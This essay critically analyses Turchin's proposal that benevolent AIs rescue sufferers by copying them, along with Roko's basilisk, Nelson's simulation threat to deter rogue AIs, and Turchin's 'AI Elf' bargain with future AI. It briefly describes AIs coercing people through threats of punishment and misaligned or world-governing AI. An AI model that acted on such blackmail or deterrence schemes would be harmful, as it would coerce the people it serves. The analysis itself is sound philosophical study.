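In the comments on *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, Turchin proposed that Benevolent AIs simulate Evil AIs and punish any that torture people, hoping the threat would reduce the number of opponents. A critic replied that unfriendly AIs could have so many different goals that no general deterrent makes sense. Turchin answered that a Benevolent AI could predict the main types, and referred to *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), his open letter to future machines. The idea of using simulations as a deterrent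 came from Rolf Nelson, who promised in 2007 that a friendly AI, if anyone built one, would copy rogue AIs into simulations and switch off those that destroyed humanity. A rogue AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason not to destroy humanity.

### Roko's basilisk

In a better-known argument, a future AI also punishes others for what they did. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. The threat would make people give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. Readers named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because those who had heard the argument were supposedly most at risk.

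*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko thought the danger was a reason not to build that kind of AI. He wasn't trying to raise money. Most of the argument's fame came after Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years.

Other users rejected the argument, mainly because punishment would gain the AI nothing. By the time it exists, people will already have given or not, and torturing them would only waste resources. Roko's reply depends on the same reasoning that lets copies of the same agent cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If a person today could predict the AI's decision exactly, an AI that would punish her could influence her before it existed. But Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that nobody knows enough about a future AI to make such a prediction. The AI would also prefer to have people believe the threat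 without having to carry it out. Anyone who could enter into such a bargain would do better to have a firm policy of ignoring blackmail, since nobody gains by threatening a person who never gives in.

Turchin mentions the basilisk as a way for a possible future to affect the past, but he says it works by "a decision theory trick, not indexical uncertainty". That is true of Roko's version, though *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to rebuild the argument with the self-sampling assumption. Suppose that, without simulations, one person in 10,000 ever wonders whether to help create simulated people who will suffer if they refuse to do the same. If somebody has filled the universe with simulations of people wondering this, nearly every observer wonders about it. Finding yourself wondering about it would then favour the simulated universe by a factor of 10,000. But this matters only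 if such a universe was reasonably likely to begin with, and the post gives no reason to think it was.

Roko's AI tries to change what people do before it exists, so its victims have to know about it. Turchin's AI tries to change what a sufferer experiences next. The girl in the fire doesn't have to know anything about her rescuers, although the AIs that share the work do have to predict one another.

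The main objection to the basilisk also doesn't apply to the rescue. A Benevolent AI aims to relieve pain, so if Turchin is right about identity and measure, it has a reason to make the copies whether or not anyone expected it to, and it doesn't have to threaten anybody. His plan to punish Evil AIs, however, is open to the objection. An Evil AI in another universe has already made its decision, and punishing a simulation of it uses computing power that could go to its victims. The plan therefore needs the same kind of commitment as Roko's AI.

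### The AI Elf

Turchin doesn't call the rescue a benign inverse of the basilisk in the paper, though that would be a natural description. He explicitly reverses Roko's argument in a separate proposal, which he calls the "AI Elf" in *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021).

Turchin first argues that the basilisk's threat is unlikely to influence people. Many have heard of it, and it doesn't seem to have changed what they do. Most people already expect to die and still do little to prevent it, so a distant punishment is unlikely to move them either. A future AI would know this and wouldn't bother with the threat. Turchin also notes that the basilisk constrains the AI more than it constrains people, because the bargain fails if the AI has any reason not to keep its side. He proposes using this to place obligations on the AI.

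Under the AI Elf deal, the AI rewards people for creating it. If it gave $1 million to everyone and $2 million to those who had helped, the others would in effect be punished, which Turchin thinks would lead back to the basilisk. He therefore has the AI reward everybody equally, by being benevolent. Whatever its final goal, the AI spends at least a thousandth of its resources on preserving human lives, preventing suffering and respecting human wishes. (Elsewhere in the letter he asks for only a millionth, which for an AI with a whole galaxy would still be the energy of 100,000 stars.) In return, people build the AI as soon as they reasonably can and don't give it dangerous goals. If there is no deal, they ban the research and build no AI.

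That last condition is a threat, and not a very credible one, since it requires all of humanity to hold back. The AI Elf also has the same timing problem as the basilisk. Once it exists, people have done their part, and it gains nothing more from them by keeping its side of the bargain. Turchin tries to solve this by suggesting that aliens, later versions of the AI, or the owners of a simulation it might be living in could judge whether to trust it by how it treated its creators. An AI that took this possibility seriously would have a reason to keep the bargain, provided it also believed that those observers cared about humans or about promises.

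## Whether the procedure reduces suffering

Even if copies change what a sufferer should expect, and Benevolent AIs have enough computing power to make them, the original pain still happens, unchanged. Whether the rescue reduces suffering therefore depends on what we count.

### Ten seconds of agony

Suppose a person is in agony for ten one-second moments, and an AI makes 1,000 copies for each moment. In Turchin's first version, the AI copies the painful moments themselves, which adds 10,000 seconds of agony (nearly three hours) to the original ten. In the revised version, it copies only the moment that comes next, when the pain has stopped. This adds 10,000 moments of relief, but the original ten seconds of agony remain.

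| | No rescue | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of agony | 10 | 10,010 | 10 |
| First seconds of relief | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Agony as a share of these seconds | 100% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Further agony she should expect after the first second | 9 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 0.001 seconds |

The last row uses Turchin's step-by-step reckoning, which gives her a 1 in 1,001 chance of staying in pain each time.

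A total view adds up everyone's experiences, wherever they occur. If we add up only the suffering, the first version is about a thousand times worse than doing nothing, as Turchin admitted when he proposed it, and the revised version leaves the total unchanged. If happiness counts too, the revised version is an improvement, but only because it adds 10,000 happy people.

On an average view, the procedure reduces suffering if it lowers the share of experience that is agony. The revised version cuts that share from 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But the first version can lower it too. If each copy has one happy hour after its second of agony, agony makes up less than 0.03 per cent of the total. The average view is hard to trust if it can justify an AI inflicting three hours of agony to improve an average.

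Turchin needs a third view, on which the value of the rescue depends on how much suffering each person can expect from her present moment onward. After the first second of agony, she would have had nine more to come without the rescue, but with it she should expect about a thousandth of a second. In the comments on *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, he conceded that a friendly AI can't reduce the number of suffering moments and can only create "an immediate way out" of each one. He thought a total utilitarian would see no difference, but that for any particular observer it would be salvation.

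Even on this view, the figure of 0.001 depends on dividing the chances separately at each step. On David Lewis's view of persons, 10,001 people share the first second, and 1,000 of them leave the fire after each of the ten seconds. If she is equally likely to be any of them, she should expect about 4.5 more seconds of agony, so the rescue only halves her expected pain. Making a million copies per second instead of 1,000 wouldn't help, because as many people would still leave after the tenth second as after the first. To reduce her expected pain further, the AI would have to make most of its copies at the start.

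### Copying the pain itself

One commenter told Turchin that something may have "gone terribly wrong" if a method for preventing s-risks simulates huge amounts of intense suffering. Turchin accepted the objection, and he adds in the paper that the first version of the procedure would be perverse even if no Evil AI existed, because the Benevolent AI would still model possible Evil AIs and create all their victims to save them.

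One could defend the first version by denying that the copied moments add any pain. A forum post, *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, describes an "Ignore-Copies" view, on which the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and so can't matter. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that we should reject this kind of view. If copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, then the pain is no moral reason against copying it. And if the universe is infinite, nobody could ever cause any pain, because every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already.

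Turchin assumes that everything possible exists. If exact copies count as a single moral object, neither the copied agony nor the relief would add anything, since both also exist elsewhere. Turchin briefly considers this view of copies and says that "some unease remains".

He originally defended the procedure differently, proposing that very short pain should count for less because intense pain is bearable when it lasts only a tenth of a second. A commenter replied that such pain is about a tenth as bad as a full second of it. People may cope better when they expect pain to end soon, but a copy of S(t) has to expect exactly what S(t) expects. If the AI let her know that relief was coming, she would no longer be a copy, and the algorithm wouldn't work.

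Two examples in Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023) support the commenter. Someone whose pain lasts six minutes is no better off for believing that it lasted five. A mind that forgets everything after a second is still worse off with two minutes of pain than with one, although it can't tell the difference. Even if we credit the first version with sparing the woman nine seconds of pain, it would reduce total suffering only if each of the 10,000 copied seconds counted for less than a thousandth of an ordinary one.

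The paper keeps the more defensible assumption that suffering is bad for its length and inescapability as well as its intensity. Turchin admits that this may conflict with utilitarian views on which pain adds up. Many people would agree with him that ten seconds of agony for one person is worse than one second each for ten people. But the person in the original timeline still suffers for all ten seconds in a row. Her pain is shorter only if we already accept that she should expect to escape it, so the assumption can't by itself show that the rescue does any good.

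A commenter on LessWrong made the objection by comparing the procedure to a parent's behavior. Someone who never wanted children decides to have some, abuses them when they are small, then stops. He defends himself by saying that in an infinite universe other parents are already abusing children just like these, and most of them will never stop. Because he had his children, he argues, an abused child can hope to be one of them, and so hope that the abuse will end. The commenter thought nobody should accept this excuse from a parent, and saw no reason to accept it from an AI.

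Turchin agreed that this was a problem and answered with the revised version. In this version, the parent raises healthy children and tells them that their lives used to be very bad. Turchin conceded that it may be wrong to lie to children, but suggested that the parent could present the story as a scary film or a bad dream. He had often been relieved to wake from nightmares himself. This parent no longer abuses anyone, so the original objection fails, but the parent still seems to be deceiving the children.

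The revision also doesn't remove all the new pain, because the first successors still suffer when the rescuers let an Evil AI's worst torments taper off. If each of the 10,000 successors feels a thousandth of the original pain for one second, together they add as much pain as the original ten seconds, so the rescue would double the total suffering.

### Why not simply create happy people?

Turchin also argued on the forum that the revised version would increase total happiness, because being saved from agony would be the happiest moment of all. He compared it to an angel telling a cancer patient that her disease has just disappeared, and said that anyone who has had a negative result from a cancer test may know the feeling. But relief fades, so it would take up only a small part of lives that Turchin wants to last forever.

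A commenter answered that the AI could simply create people with happy lives, and that their relation to a past sufferer is "irrelevant and inefficient". If relief is the best experience available, the AI can create people who believe they have just escaped pain, whether or not anyone actually felt it.

Turchin replied that if the links between moments don't matter, as this critic seemed to think, then any happy moment dilutes past suffering, because it lowers the chance of finding oneself in a painful one. Here Turchin concedes most of the critic's point, because the AI could then skip the difficult work of recreating particular people, and the salvation algorithm would amount only to advice to create a lot of happiness.

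Turchin's plan to deter Evil AIs by punishing simulated ones is the only one of his replies that would reduce the number of moments of agony. It is doubtful, though, that the deterrent would work. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, also suggest that it could take trillions of simulations to make every possible evil AI unsure whether it is in one. Even a working deterrent wouldn't help the girl in the burning flat, because the fire wasn't caused by an AI.

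A commenter also objected that the procedure is "just shifting expectations around, trying to create a free lunch". In the first version, one sufferer in a thousand supposedly feels better, but the other 999 feel slightly worse because the AI makes them fear that their pain will go on, when it could have guaranteed them a good life. The commenter added that the trick requires people in bad situations to believe that someone will build such an AI, and that there are easier ways to cheer people up.

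The last point doesn't count against the proposal, because the rescue doesn't depend on what sufferers believe. The revision also addresses the problem of the 999, since the relieved copies can tell at once that the pain has stopped.

The complaint about a free lunch is harder to answer. If a vaccine cuts a million people's risk of an illness from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, about 90,000 fewer of them fall ill. Now suppose that a million people each burn for ten seconds, and the AI cuts the further agony each should expect from nine seconds to a thousandth of a second. All of them still burn for ten seconds. Turchin can reply that the 10 billion relieved successors are the same people, now safe. If he is right about identity and measure, each victim has gained something that a count of total suffering leaves out. But the benefit is unusual because it improves the victims' prospects without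 shortening anyone's pain.

A commenter who cared mainly about observer-moments advised Turchin to list his ethical intuitions among his assumptions. The paper does this for the importance of duration, but its moral argument depends mostly on the view that prospects matter even when they leave the amount of pain unchanged, and the paper doesn't defend that view.

### Memories of an agony they never felt

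The 1,000 people whom the AI creates after the first second remember one second of agony, and the last 1,000 remember ten. Together, the 10,000 relieved successors remember 55,000 seconds of agony, although only ten seconds happened.

Whether the procedure deceives the successors depends on copy-friendly identity, the view that an exact enough copy of a person is that person. If Turchin is right, a successor who remembers burning is the woman who was burning, so her memory is true and she has been saved. If he is wrong, she is a new person with a false past. Likewise, an angel who tells a successor that her cancer has gone is describing an illness her body never had. The AI could explain to each successor how she came to exist and let her decide whether the memory is hers. This wouldn't spoil the rescue, since she only has to remember the painful moment.

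She may still have been wronged, since the memory could be traumatic until the AI softens it. She can hardly complain about her life as a whole if it goes on happily forever, and without the memory the AI would have made somebody else. But the AI gives her the memory to help the woman in the fire, not for her own benefit. If the two aren't the same person, the AI uses one person as a means of rescuing another, and the rescue fails.

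The AI also has to produce these memories without causing the pain. If it generates a mind at random, it can start with the relieved moment, so nobody lives through the fire again. But Turchin has also suggested recreating the dead by simulating human history, and a faithful simulation would include the fire. If the AI simulated the fire once and copied the woman from there, it would add another ten seconds of agony. If it ran a separate simulation for each successor, someone would actually live through all 55,000 seconds.

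Some people call any simulation of the past "mindcrime" because the simulated people would suffer. Turchin and colleagues answer that a benevolent AI could switch off a simulated person's experience whenever her pain became intense. She would keep behaving normally as a philosophical zombie, a being that acts like a conscious person but feels nothing. Afterwards she would have "bleak and false memories" of the pain.

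Philosophical zombies would suit the revised algorithm very well if they were possible, because the AI could simulate the woman's agony without anyone feeling it. The paper leaves open whether they can exist, and it mentions the view that consciousness may be a general side effect of computation. If that view is correct, an AI that computes the woman's agony in enough detail to get her memories right has made her feel it. The revised algorithm would then avoid new suffering only if the AI never had to simulate the fire.

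The same paper calls the manipulation of measure, which is the purpose of the salvation algorithm, questionable in both "feasibility and desirability".

### If the rescue goes wrong

Turchin concedes that a mistake could cause the suffering that the project is meant to cure. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning to be very careful with any design that is close to one that would create an s-risk. The salvation algorithm is very close to such a design because it needs a machine that can find every possible mind at its worst moment and control what that mind feels next. In the ten-second example, if the relief fails for 10 of the 10,000 copies for one second each, the AI doubles the total agony. An error could also make a copy suffer forever when it was meant to live happily forever.

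The AI could also be less benevolent than it seems. Turchin borrows another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which an AI meant to make people happy fills the universe with pictures of smiling faces. On the forum, Turchin considered that the AI might have the wrong theory of personal identity, and answered that such an AI would cause many other problems anyway, such as when uploading people's minds to computers. That is true, but those problems give us more reason to worry about the rescue.

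Even a successful rescue would use a great deal of resources. To be sure of outnumbering Evil AIs, the Benevolent AIs would have to turn most of the available matter in their universes into computers, and Turchin accepts that they might still lose. He imagines a universe full of simulations that try to resurrect every ant that ever lived. The same matter could support many much happier people, or be used for interesting things that we can't yet imagine.

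It could also support other civilisations. Turchin uses the term "a-risks" for the danger that alien civilisations will never arise because settlers from Earth have taken their matter first. He can't dismiss this loss on the grounds that those aliens exist in some other universe, because he thinks it is worth making more of the cancer patient's cured successors even though they also exist in some other universe.

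Turchin therefore says that nobody should make an AI carry out the rescue before it is superintelligent, has proven its benevolence and can decide for itself whether the idea is good. He doesn't explain what would count as proof. Even a benevolent AI might decide against the rescue. If it adds up everyone's experiences, it would count ten seconds of agony with or without the rescue, and might prefer to use the matter to create other happy people. It would have a special reason to rescue the woman only if it cared about her prospects in the way Turchin does.

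Turchin's conclusion is hard to reconcile with this condition. He recommends including the cure of past suffering among the possible goals of a global AI that irreversibly becomes a world government. If its makers built that goal in, the AI would not be free to decide that the rescue was a bad idea.
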